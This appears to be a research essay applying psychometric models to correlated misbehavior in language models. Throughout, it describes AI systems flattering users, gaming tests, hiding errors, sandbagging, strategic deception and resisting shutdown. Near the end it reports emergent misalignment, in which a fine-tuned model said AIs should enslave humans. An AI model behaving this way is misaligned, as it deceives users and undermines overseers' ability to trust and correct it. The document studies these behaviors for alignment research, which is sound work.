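Partial correlations provide another check besides the tetrad differences, as van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp (2016) prove in *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations*. If one factor produces all the correlations, the partial correlation between two measures, holding all the others constant, must lie between zero and their ordinary correlation. For measures 1 and 2, it equals

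λ₁λ₂(1 − K) / √((1 − λ₁²K)(1 − λ₂²K))

where K is the share of the factor's variance that the other measures can predict. K is always between 0 and 1, because the other measures carry some information about the factor but never determine it completely. The numerator therefore has the same sign as the correlation, λ₁λ₂. Since λ₁² and λ₂² are less than 1, both brackets under the root are larger than 1 − K, and so is the root itself. The partial correlation must then be closer to zero than λ₁λ₂.

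In the invented table, flattery and overselling correlate at 0.72. Gaming tests and hiding errors together predict 60% of the variance in the common cause, and holding them constant reduces the correlation to 0.51. A partial correlation that was zero, negative or above 0.72 would have contradicted the common-cause model.

Van Bork and her colleagues later turned this result into a statistical test that resamples the data many times to check whether such a violation is larger than chance would explain. In one data set, eight pairs of measures failed, four because the sign changed and four because the partial correlation was stronger.

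Mutualism can violate the rule even when every trait helps others and all the correlations are positive. Van der Maas and colleagues mention that no factor model is equivalent if the couplings form a circle. Suppose four traits form a circle and each helps its two neighbors with a coupling of 0.25. By the steady-state formula, neighbors correlate at 0.55 and opposite traits at 0.38. The tetrad differences reach 0.16, so one factor cannot fit. The partial correlation between opposite traits is −0.11, although neither affects the other directly. Both help the same two neighbors, so holding those neighbors constant creates a negative association.

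Missing edges also count as evidence against a single common cause. *Relations between Networks, Regression, Partial Correlation, and the Latent Variable Model* proves that such a cause leaves every pair of measures connected, but the edges can be too weak to detect. In a sample of 1,000 people, an edge of 0.063, as in the 16-trait example, has a standard error of about 0.032, so a conventional significance test would find only about half of that example's 120 edges. If a researcher deleted the others, the network would look sparse even though a common cause had produced the data.

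In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, Shalizi wonders whether the geometry of the scores, rather than their correlations, could distinguish the models, but allows that he may have missed something. Each test-taker's scores on three tests can be plotted as a point in three-dimensional space. If there is one factor, the expected scores all lie on a straight line, because the expected score on each test is a fixed multiple of g. In a sampling model with more bonds than tests, the expected scores can lie anywhere.

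Shalizi's idea would work only if the specific part of each score in Spearman's equation were pure measurement error, but it can also include lasting abilities. An evaluator could average out nearly all the error by running each language model thousands of times. But if the models also had lasting habits specific to each test, their average scores would still lie off the line, even with a common cause.

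### Contests of fit on intelligence tests

A single factor does not fit scores on real intelligence tests, so the main comparison is between networks and models that combine g with group factors. In 2017, van der Maas and colleagues compared models of scores on the third edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS). After they removed the edges that were not statistically significant, their network fitted better than both a model with correlated group factors and a model with g above the group factors.

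In *Extending psychometric network analysis*, Kan, van der Maas and Levine (2019) developed a way to calculate the same fit statistics for networks as for factor models. They applied it to the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-IV) and concluded that their results were more consistent with mutualism than with mainstream g theory. Their simulations suggested that the network's advantage was unlikely to come from having too many parameters. They did not rule out common influences, such as genetic ones.

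McFarland challenged this conclusion in *The Effects of Using Partial or Uncorrected Correlation Matrices* (2020). He found that latent-variable models generally fitted better than networks, and suggested that the earlier results depended on analyzing partial correlations rather than the original correlations. *How to compare psychometric factor and network models* (2020) reanalyzed WAIS data in reply and again supported the network interpretation. It also found that the networks replicated across the samples used to standardize the test.

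A separate reply, *Investigating the Structure of Intelligence Using Latent Variable and Psychometric Network Modeling*, reanalyzed McFarland's WAIS-IV data and found that both kinds of model fitted adequately. It concluded that researchers should choose the model that matches their theory. That is reasonable for expressing a theory mathematically, but the model's fit then cannot serve as evidence for the theory.

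A more flexible model also has an advantage in fit before anyone collects data. A battery of 15 tests has 105 pairwise correlations. A one-factor model must reproduce them with 15 loadings, while a network can have up to 105 edges, enough to fit any correlations perfectly. Researchers usually correct for this with a criterion such as the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty of ln(n) for each parameter, where n is the number of people. With 1,000 people, an extra edge improves the criterion only if it lowers minus twice the log-likelihood by more than 6.9.

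This penalty counts the edges in the final network but does not fully account for the search that selected them. Fifteen tests allow more than 10³¹ networks, and a search through so many will pick up some chance patterns. Testing the chosen network on new people is a better safeguard, so the replication across standardization samples is some evidence against overfitting. It does not show what causes the correlations, because g and a stable set of group factors would also produce similar correlations in each sample.

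Factor models can also be too flexible. In a bifactor model, each test depends directly on a general factor, g, and usually also on a group factor. This gives the model more freedom than one in which g affects tests only through the group factors. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* points out that a more complex model is more likely to fit any data set. A bifactor model can also summarize network data well, even if no general cause produced them, because the variance in a network can be divided into general, shared and unique parts.

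Problems in fitting a model can also distort a comparison. In some bifactor models, one factor collapses, meaning its loadings nearly vanish and it no longer represents anything distinct. Critics say this happened in Knyspel and Plomin's 2024 comparison of factor and network models on twin data. If so, any poor fit of that model would be weak evidence about whether intelligence has a general cause.

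Even without such problems, which model fits best can depend on chance. In an article on general factors in psychopathology, van Bork and colleagues warn that researchers often compare models that are almost indistinguishable statistically but have radically different interpretations. Small differences between samples can then lead to very different theories. When a network fits clearly better, this shows only that it fits better than the particular factor models in the comparison, since other latent-variable models could match its correlations exactly.

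## Experiments on which the models make different predictions

Models that imply the same correlations can make different predictions about what happens when someone changes one behavior. Epskamp and colleagues use the example of insomnia and feelings of worthlessness in depression. If insomnia contributes to the feelings of worthlessness, a treatment that cures only the insomnia should also reduce those feelings. If both are effects of a common cause, the treatment should leave the feelings unchanged.

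Biologists study how genes regulate one another by disturbing each gene in turn and recording what happens to the others. *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (Waldorp, Kossakowski and van der Maas, 2021) proposes the same design for psychology. The results can go into a response matrix, where row i records how much each behavior, including i itself, changes when an experimenter pushes behavior i. Unlike a correlation matrix, a response matrix need not be symmetric, because pushing flattery may change cheating even if pushing cheating doesn't change flattery. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured matrices of this kind for 24 traits of language models in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*.

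Intervening on one behavior changes another only if the first affects the second, directly or through other causes. The entry gives the total effect over all these paths.

The results also depend on what the experimenter changes and how. A hard intervention fully determines a behavior, as when an evaluator writes a cheating step into a transcript and has the model continue from there. A soft intervention, such as a prompt that encourages cheating, adds to the usual causes of the behavior and leaves them in place. An experimenter may also be able to change the causes inside the system directly.

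### Pushing a common cause

In Spearman's model, raising g by an amount δ raises the score on test j by λⱼδ. With the loadings from the first invented table, raising g by half a standard deviation raises flattery by 0.45 standard deviations, overselling by 0.40, gaming tests by 0.35 and hiding errors by 0.30.

Suppose an experimenter aims at each behavior in turn, but every push works by changing g. If the push aimed at behavior i changes g by δᵢ, the response matrix is

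Rᵢⱼ = δᵢλⱼ

If a push changes only the common factor, its row is a multiple of the same list of loadings, whichever behavior the experimenter was aiming at. If it changes only the specific part of behavior i, only the diagonal entry is nonzero. If it changes both, the other entries stay in proportion to the loadings, but the diagonal entry is larger or smaller than that proportion would give.

*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model* (2020) turns this proportionality into a formal test. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt prove that if a treatment affects the measures only through one latent variable, its effect on each measure, divided by that measure's loading, must be the same for every measure. If a treatment changed flattery but not overselling, the test would reject this explanation, even if a single factor fitted the correlations perfectly.

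Such a failure shows that the treatment did not act only through g, but g could still produce the correlations if the treatment acted on the specific part of flattery. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt found strong evidence against a stricter model than Spearman's, using data on life satisfaction and later deaths. In the stricter model, nothing can affect a measure except through the latent variable, and the measures have no effects of their own. Epskamp and colleagues would not count this evidence against a common cause, because they allow its effects to have separate consequences. For example, hot water raises the reading on a thermometer and boils an egg, but only the egg relieves hunger. Experiments that change the behaviors are therefore better evidence than data on what the behaviors lead to.

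Proportional rows would be evidence of a common cause, but they would not show that the cause is a goal. If it is a goal, the proportions should change with the setting, because a goal affects a behavior only in settings where the behavior serves that goal.

### Removing bonds

In a sampling model, changing one bond affects scores only on the tests that use it. Changing any one of Thomson's dice, for instance, would change at most five of the ten scores.

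In the example with 10,000 small causes of misbehavior, about 535 contribute to flattery and hiding errors but not to overselling or gaming tests. If an experimenter lowered each of these by a tenth of a standard deviation, flattery would fall by 0.59 standard deviations and hiding errors by 0.89, while the other two behaviors would not change. A single common cause could not produce this result, because changing it would also change overselling and gaming tests.

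Pushing a whole behavior is less informative. Suppose the experimenter raises all the bonds of test i by the same small amount, ε. The score on test i rises by nᵢε and the score on test j by nᵢⱼε, since the tests share nᵢⱼ bonds. If each bond has a variance of 1, the standard deviations of the scores are √nᵢ and √nⱼ. Raising test i by one standard deviation therefore raises test j by

nᵢⱼ / √(nᵢnⱼ) = rᵢⱼ

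standard deviations. The response matrix is simply the correlation matrix. Raising flattery by one standard deviation raises overselling by 0.72, gaming tests by 0.63 and hiding errors by 0.54, which are in proportion to their loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. An experimenter who pushed only whole behaviors could easily conclude that there was a common cause. The difference appears only when the experimenter changes smaller groups of bonds.

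### Raising one limit under mutualism

In the mutualism model, an experimenter can push a trait by raising its limit, K, and the steady-state formula gives the response of every trait. With 16 traits and couplings of 0.05, raising one trait's limit by 1 raises that trait by 1.2/1.05 = 1.14 and each of the others by 0.2/1.05 = 0.19.

Equal couplings give a symmetric response matrix, and unequal ones generally do not. The one-way couplings that reproduced the first invented table, in which flattery promotes the other three behaviors, give the following responses:

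| Limit raised by 1 | Flattery | Overselling | Gaming tests | Hiding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Overselling | 0 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Gaming tests | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Hiding errors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is the same as in the sampling model, so pushing flattery alone could not distinguish the two models. Pushing overselling could, because flattery would rise by 0.72 under sampling and stay the same under mutualism. If hiding errors promoted the other behaviors instead, the zeros would be above the diagonal. The response matrix therefore shows the direction of influence, which the correlations could not show.

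The entries are total effects, so flattery's effect of 0.54 on hiding errors is larger than their direct coupling of 0.36. If the matrix includes every trait that matters and each push reaches only one of them, the experimenter can recover the direct couplings from

M = I − (Rᵀ)⁻¹

Biologists have also used a shortcut that deletes a direct link between two variables if their total association is weaker than every link on an indirect route between them. Waldorp and colleagues show that this can delete real links. In their example, one variable affects another by two indirect routes, and every link on those routes has a strength of −0.2. Each route contributes −0.2 × −0.2 = 0.04. Adding a direct link of −0.1 brings the total to −0.02, so the shortcut deletes the direct link. They prefer a method that searches for the predictors whose relation to a behavior stays the same in every experiment.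 However, they assume that influences never form loops, and mutualism usually involves loops.

### Forcing a behavior in a network

In the network of cheating, concealing and overselling, each behavior occurs in 50% of runs. If an evaluator prevents cheating, the other two have only each other to trigger them. The four possible combinations have exponentials of 1, 0.368, 0.368 and 0.368, so the rate of concealing is

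(0.368 + 0.368) / 2.104 = 0.35

If the evaluator forces cheating to be on, its edges raise the other two thresholds from −1 to 0. The exponentials become 1, 1, 1 and 2.718, so the rate of concealing is 3.718 / 5.718 = 0.65. Overselling changes by the same amount. With about 40 runs in each condition, the evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

In the item-response model that matches this network, the behaviors have a common cause, so forcing cheating on or off would leave the probability of each of the other two at 0.50. The evaluator has to intervene to distinguish the two explanations, because when the AI is free to cheat or not, both predict concealing in 65% of the runs with cheating and 35% of the runs without it.

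If the data came from selection instead, as in the model that Kruis and Maris describe in *Three representations of the Ising model* (2016), forcing cheating on or off would not change the true rate of concealing. The evaluator would see this only by counting every run. If the evaluator kept discarding mixed runs at the same rate, the remaining runs would again show rates of 65% and 35%.

Epskamp and colleagues also suggest changing the connections between behaviors. If an experimenter cut all three edges in the example, the correlations would disappear. A common-cause model has no such connections. For a language model, an evaluator could delete the record of cheating from the transcript before giving the model a chance to conceal the cheating. If the record triggers concealment, deleting it should reduce concealment even though the model cheated.

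They also recommend measuring a system at short intervals. A strongly connected network that is close to a tipping point recovers slowly from small disturbances, so each measurement resembles the previous one more than usual.

In systems of this kind, the best intervention need not act on the original cause. Van der Maas and colleagues mention that biologists sometimes clear a cloudy lake by removing most of its fish, which can work better than reducing the fertilizer that most likely caused the problem. Similarly, stopping one behavior might reduce all the others even if that behavior did not start them.

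### Learning systems and frozen systems

The mechanisms also operate at different times. Mutualism works while a system is learning, and a network works while the system is behaving. A common cause or a set of shared bonds can be present in a system that has stopped learning, such as a language model with frozen weights.

An evaluator can start by making a frozen AI system cheat in one session, then test concealment in a separate session with no memory of the first. None of the four models predicts a change in concealment in this case. If the evaluator tests concealment later in the same session, the network model predicts a change. If the evaluator changes a component inside the frozen system, the common-cause model predicts that all the behaviors will change, even in separate sessions, while the sampling model predicts changes only in the behaviors that use that component.

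Testing mutualism requires training the system further. Suppose that all the traits in the 16-trait example have the same growth rate and limit, and that an experimenter raises one trait's limit after the traits have settled but while the system can still learn. By the growth equation, when that trait has made 56% of its eventual gain, the others have made only about 9% of theirs. When it has made 93%, they have made about 63%. If training directly changed a common cause or shared bonds, the behaviors would instead change together. The experimenter therefore needs to test the system repeatedly during training to see whether the other traits lag.

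| Model | Intervention | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Raise the cause | All behaviors change in proportion to their loadings |
| Common cause | Change one behavior's specific part | Only that behavior changes |
| Sampling | Remove a bond | Only the behaviors that use the bond change |
| Sampling | Force one behavior without changing its bonds | No other behavior changes |
| Mutualism | Raise one trait's limit during learning | The traits it promotes change later, according to the couplings |
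| Mutualism | Change one trait in a frozen system | No other trait changes |
| Network | Force one behavior on or off | Behaviors it influences change within the same session |
| Network | Cut the links between behaviors | The correlations disappear |
| Network | Force one behavior, then test another in a separate session without memory | The other behavior does not change |

### Interventions that change several causes

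All these predictions assume that the experimenter changes only the intended part of the system. Dong gives a standard definition of an ideal intervention on X for measuring X's effect on Y in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*. The intervention must override the other causes of X, affect Y only through X, and be independent of anything else that affects Y.

Psychologists can rarely meet these conditions. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that psychological interventions are usually both soft and "fat-handed", meaning that they change several variables at once. Therapy for insomnia, for example, may also give a patient hope and company. Softness is the lesser problem because, as Dong points out, soft interventions can give reliable results when researchers use them correctly. Fat-handed interventions can make the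 response matrix show links that do not exist. Suppose that flattery and overselling have no influence on each other, but training against flattery also directly reduces overselling by half as much. The matrix entry for flattery's effect on overselling would then be half the size of the diagonal entry for flattery, when it should be zero.

Side effects can be mistaken for a common cause. If every training set makes the model write in a more cautious tone, and the tone affects each behavior's score to a different degree, the side effects will form the same pattern in every row, as the formula Rᵢⱼ = δᵢλⱼ predicts for a common cause.

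Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their examples never isolated a single trait, because ordinary text contains hints about many kinds of behavior. Even training on examples meant to bring out no particular trait changed the models' scores. A response matrix therefore needs a control row from neutral training to subtract from the others. Pushing the same behavior in several unrelated ways also helps, since the side effects are then less likely to be the same each time. The diagonal shows whether each push changed the behavior it targeted. If it didn't, zeros in the rest of that row mean little.

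Forcing a language model to cheat, by giving it a transcript in which it has already cheated, may change its internal state, and that state may also govern concealment. Concealment would then increase even though a common cause produced both behaviors. The increase would disappear if the experimenter could hold the internal state fixed while forcing the model to cheat.

Eronen also warns that psychologists can control for other factors only at the group level, and that group results do not establish what causes what in an individual. This is less of a problem for language models, because an evaluator can run identical copies of one model with and without the intervention, as many times as necessary.

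### Several causes that look like one

An experimenter can also change what appears to be one cause but is really several. Dong's example is total cholesterol, which is mostly the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets could reduce total cholesterol by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart. Better control of outside factors would not solve this problem, because the effect of total cholesterol is not well defined.

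An internal measure of misbehavior in a language model could have the same fault. Suppose it is the sum of two causes, A and B. Each unit of A raises both flattery and cheating by 1, while each unit of B raises flattery by 1 and lowers cheating by 1. Raising the sum by 1 always raises flattery by 1, but cheating rises by 1 if only A changes, falls by 1 if only B changes, and stays the same if both change equally. Laboratories could therefore report conflicting effects on cheating even if all of them measured correctly.

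The remedy is to vary A and B separately. If the responses are not in proportion to one another, there must be more than one cause. But if every available intervention changes A and B in the same ratio, the two will look like one cause however often the experimenter repeats the test. A coarse variable can still be worth keeping if its components have similar effects, because it is often easier to measure and applies to more cases. Dong therefore does not conclude that researchers should always use the finest variables available.

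### Mixtures of mechanisms

Van der Maas and colleagues suggested in 2006, and again in 2017, that a full explanation of intelligence might need a general cause, sampling and mutualism together. A mixture fails the simplest form of every test. For instance, if behaviors share a common cause and also affect each other directly, pushing one behavior changes others, and pushing the cause changes all of them, but not in proportion to their loadings on it.

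The experiments can still help measure how much each mechanism contributes. Suppose concealing occurs in 65% of runs in which a model chooses to cheat and 35% of runs in which it does not, a gap of 30 percentage points. When an evaluator forces cheating on or off without side effects, the rates are 58% and 42%, so cheating accounts for 16 points of the gap. The other 14 must come from something else, such as a common cause or an effect of concealing on cheating. Forcing concealing on and off would test for that effect, and repeating both experiments with the suspected common cause held fixed would show how much of the remaining gap it explains.

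## Correlated misbehavior measured across AI models

Most data on correlated misbehavior come from comparing the scores of different AI models, not from experiments that change one behavior. Petrova and Burden tested an unusually wide range of behaviors and found a general factor in the scores of 24 models.

### A general factor in 24 models

The models came from nine companies and faced 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors in six groups: honesty, safety, manipulation, robustness to attack, acceptance of human control, and scheming. Many scenarios apply pressure over several turns. In one, a user wants help with a pitch for a business that spends $150 to win each customer and earns back about $60. If the model objects, the user points out that WeWork and Uber also lost money for years, then claims experience with a famous startup program. The model passes if it keeps objecting and fails if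 it gives in or helps hide the problem.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored every conversation from 1 to 5, with higher scores for better behavior. As a check, five people rated each of 50 conversations, and their average scores correlated with Claude's at 0.84. The people and Claude agreed much less about which faults a conversation contained, with an overlap of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Of the 666 pairs of behaviors, 95.3% correlated positively, and the mean correlation was 0.54. The first principal component accounted for 60.2% of the variance and the second for 7.8%. If every pair correlated at 0.54, the first component would account for 55%. Self-preservation was the only behavior with a negative loading on the first component, at −0.113. The other loadings ranged from 0.232 for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) to 0.963 for strategic deception.

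Petrova and Burden conclude that alignment "behaves as a unified construct", much like g. They suggest that training on one behavior may improve others and that a few well-chosen tests might stand in for the rest. They do not claim that the factor is a goal. They concede that the factor structure may be unstable with so few models, that AI judges may share blind spots, and that the correlations could come from developers applying similar training to many behaviors.

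The small sample also rules out one check for a common cause. The check uses partial correlations, which require inverting the correlation matrix, and that matrix has no inverse when there are fewer models than behaviors.

### Rival explanations of the same scores

A single common cause could produce these scores, but so could the other mechanisms. In a sampling model where each behavior draws on a random set of small causes, strategic deception would draw on 93% of them and sandbagging on 5%, the squares of their loadings. Some overlap is very likely, because several of the 37 behaviors are close in meaning. For example, deception and strategic deception are separate entries that correlate at 0.932.

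In a mutualism model, 37 equally coupled traits would correlate at 0.54 if each coupling were about 0.024. That coupling is 85% of the level at which the traits would grow without limit, so they would have to strengthen one another a great deal during training.

A network could link these behaviors only within a conversation. In the startup scenario, a model that gives in to the user may then help mislead investors. If this also happens in scenarios that test for deception, a model's tendency to give in to pressure will lower its deception score too.

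Even if the misbehavior has a common cause inside the models, that cause need not be a goal. In many of the scenarios, the bad behavior is what the user asks for. In one, the user starts with questions about password safety and ends by asking how to get into someone else's account. A model that tends to do what it is told would fail many such tests, whether or not it had a goal.

### Causes outside the models

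Developers differ in how much they invest in safety training, and the models' overall scores differ strongly by company:

| Company | Models | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 4.55 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 4.08 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 3.81 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 3.80 |
| Google | 4 | 3.74 |
| xAI | 1 | 3.72 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 3.46 |
| Meta | 3 | 3.43 |
| Mistral | 3 | 3.04 |

Differences between companies account for 85% of the variance in these scores, compared with about 35% if the 24 models were divided among the nine companies at random. This suggests that something companies do affects the scores, but that could include giving all their models the same goal.

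If developers are an important cause, correlations should be weaker among models from one company. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on a large set of alignment evaluations. The mean correlation was only 0.107. The first component accounted for 28.2% of the variance, more than the 15–21% that chance would give but less than half of Petrova and Burden's figure. The two results are only loosely comparable because the teams used different tests, and because models from one company may differ less to begin with.

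The OpenAI team also showed that a developer's choice of training data can change many scores together. They replaced 5% of the data in a model's reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The new model did better than one trained only on the standard data in 44 of 53 evaluations, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Training can therefore act as a common cause, though this result doesn't show whether it made one change inside the model or many.

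Differences in capability could also explain the general factor. A more capable model may behave better because it notices that a business plan makes no sense, or that a series of innocent-looking questions is leading to a theft. For the 19 models with a published capability index, Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between the index and the general factor, so capability could account for about 52% of the factor's variance. With only 19 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.88.

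Capability is unlikely to explain all of the correlation between behaviors. If all the behaviors depend equally on the general factor and are related to capability only through it, holding capability constant would lower the average correlation from 0.54 to about 0.36, which is still substantial. More capable models also don't do better on every test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Across 21 models, those with more knowledge tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.44).

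Training text that all models share cannot explain why they differ. But models that share data or design tend to resemble one another in many ways at once, so 24 related models provide less information than 24 unrelated ones. Four of Petrova and Burden's models, for example, were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. Krakauer (2026) makes the same point about capability tests in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*: models are not independent draws from a population, because developers train them on overlapping data and design each to improve on earlier ones.

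A shared judge can create correlations too. If the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored a certain style of answer higher, and this bias accounted for 10% of the variance in every score, it would add about 0.1 to every correlation. Petrova and Burden had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rescore about 450 conversations. The two models' scores correlated with Claude's at 0.77 and 0.72, and all three judges rated Claude models above the others by similar margins.

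This is good evidence that Claude did not favor its own family, but the three judges could still share a taste for the same style. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), the choice of judge accounted for at least as much of the variance in scores for one quality, "admirable", as the choice of model did. A simple remedy would be to have different judges, preferably including some humans, score different behaviors, so that no single judge's taste could make the scores correlate.

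### The exception of self-preservation

Almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to avoid being shut down, since it cannot pursue the goal once it stops running. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) for the related concern that AI systems may seek power and control as "useful intermediate means". If one such goal drove the misbehavior of all 24 models, and was stronger in some than in others, the worst-behaved models should also have resisted shutdown most. Self-preservation should then have had a high positive loading, but its loading was −0.113.

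Petrova and Burden's paper is inconsistent about what the minus sign means. Under its scoring rules, a high self-preservation score means that a model supports human control, for instance by saying that people should keep a switch to turn it off. The minus sign therefore means that models that behave better in general were slightly less supportive of such controls, but one sentence in the results states the opposite.

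The sign of self-preservation's loading is uncertain, because with 24 models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.30. But even the top of this range is below the loadings of 35 of the other 36 behaviors, so self-preservation seems less closely tied to the general factor than most behaviors are.

This is some evidence against a single long-term goal. It is weaker evidence against a goal that ends with the conversation, such as pleasing the current user, because a model does not need to survive to achieve it. The test may also have missed the tendency it was meant to measure. In the published example, a user asks the model whether it would want its kill switch removed, and a model hiding a goal would have good reason to say no.

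Models' descriptions of themselves are often a poor guide to their behavior. Contreras (2026) gave models a questionnaire about their own tendencies in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The answers formed five factors but did not match the models' behavior well. Someone who favors the single-goal hypothesis could point out that power-seeking, which should serve many of the same goals as self-preservation, had a loading of 0.737.

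### Other safety benchmarks

Other sets of tests point less clearly to a single factor. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor accounted for 47% of the variance but fitted the data badly, while three factors accounted for 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but could not determine whether there were two dimensions or three.

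Across models, scores on two tests of refusing harmful requests correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at around −0.7 with scores on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more of these harmless ones. Truthfulness had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01).

This suggests one reason why Petrova and Burden found such a strong general factor. Their 37 behaviors don't include needless refusal, so a model that refuses readily can score better on many of their tests and worse on only a few, although their judge also looked for helpfulness. Adding several tests of needless refusal would probably weaken the factor.

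Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for AI agents (models that use tools and carry out tasks) and found even less unity. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22, and they found no factors using a standard procedure for counting them. After adjusting for knowledge, the strongest correlation with an outside measure was 0.72, between two tests of compliance with harmful requests.

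Their results also show that small samples can mislead. Across the first seven models, recognizing harmless behavior and refusing harmful tasks correlated at −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports one dominant factor in models' refusals of harmful requests on different topics, and infers that the models refuse mainly through "a shared mechanism" instead of a separate circuit for each topic. The factor alone does not justify this inference, because developers who train models to refuse on one topic usually train them to refuse on the others, which would produce the same factor even with separate circuits. The paper also cites studies of models' internal workings,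 which are more relevant evidence.

### Working habits and capabilities

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for traits in records of agents at work. They sampled 27,803 runs by 80 models from a collection of 345,667 and measured 318 features, such as how often an agent states a plan or writes "please". They kept the 79 features that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models.

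These features formed six factors. Two described how agents act (planful and deliberate) and four described how they write (talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist). An absolutist model, for example, often uses words like "never" and "always".

The study is good evidence that agents differ in several lasting ways, but it has little bearing on a general factor of misbehavior because the features it measures are habits of working and writing, not faults. Zhao and colleagues also analyzed actions and language separately, using a method that keeps the factors within each analysis uncorrelated, which would divide a general factor among the others instead of revealing it.

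Five of the six factors correlated with a model's release date. The strongest correlation was −0.68, for the "responsible" factor, which measures cooperative language such as "we" and "thanks". Release date is therefore another variable that can make unrelated behaviors change together, because training methods change over the years.

Scores on different capability tests correlate strongly across AI models. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed 591 models after removing near-duplicates. Scores on 12 tests had a mean correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Models' scores on this factor correlated at 0.54 with their number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a general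 factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

In Krakauer's reanalysis of 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. After he subtracted the steady improvement with release date, the share fell to 77%. In the most recent period, it was 64% on four of the benchmarks, but that figure comes from only four models. Size and release date, neither of which is a goal, thus explain part of the positive manifold in capabilities.

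### Correlations between models and within one model

All these correlations describe how models differ from one another. Behaviors may be related differently within any one model, and the correlation there can even have the opposite sign.

Suppose that models from strict developers flatter in 10% of runs and cheat in 10%, while models from careless developers do each in 50%. The rates of flattery and cheating then correlate perfectly across models. Suppose also that no model does both in the same run, because either one is enough to win approval. The correlation across runs is then −1 for a careless model and −0.11 for a strict one. An evaluator who saw only each model's averages would think that the two behaviors went together, even though they never occur in the same run.

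*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compares ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, accuracy on a knowledge test had a correlation of −0.47 with the success rate of attacks on the model's safeguards, so greater knowledge seemed to go with greater safety. The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers removed the average for each model and each language. A model that knew more in a particular language than those averages predicted was no safer in that language.

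Comparisons between models can also miss a goal that all the models share. If all 24 of Petrova and Burden's models wanted approval equally strongly, this desire could drive much of their misbehavior without making their scores correlate, because it would not vary between models.

To find out how flattery and cheating are related in one model, an evaluator has to run that model many times on tasks where it can do both. Researchers can also make many altered copies of one model and factor-analyze their scores, which holds the developer and most of the training constant.

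## Evidence for a shared internal cause in misaligned language models

Some of the best evidence for a common cause inside language models comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model starts to misbehave broadly after researchers train it on a narrow set of bad examples. Each comparison uses altered copies of one original model, so differences between developers can't explain the results.

### Insecure code and broad misbehavior

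Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the training data was code with a security flaw and no comment or explanation. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband.

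On eight selected questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the rate was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. Stronger models were more susceptible, and the newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50%.

For comparison, Betley and colleagues trained one group of copies on secure code and another on the original insecure code, but with requests in which the user asked for the flaws, for example for educational purposes. Neither group became broadly misaligned. Since the second group was trained on the same flawed code, the flaws alone cannot explain the effect, and the researchers inferred that the apparent intent behind them matters. A third group, trained to comply with harmful requests, did so but did not misbehave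 broadly, while the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. Emergent misalignment is therefore more than a reduced tendency to refuse.

A network model can't easily explain this result, because the evaluation questions contain no earlier insecure code that could trigger a harmful answer. A common cause, shared small causes or mutualism could still explain it.

If mutualism is right, the other faults should appear after the trained one. When Betley and colleagues tracked a smaller model during training, insecure coding appeared first, and broad misalignment became detectable only after about 40 training steps. But a common cause could also produce this lag if a small change in it makes the model's code insecure and a larger change is needed to alter the opinions the model expresses.

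Nadaf found some sign of a link by calculating how the first training step would shift a model's preference between misaligned and aligned answers to unrelated questions. On 69% of question groups, insecure code shifted the preference toward misaligned answers more than the same code with an educational framing did. The difference was small, about 7% of the shift common to both versions, and ordinary chat data produced an even larger shift than insecure code.

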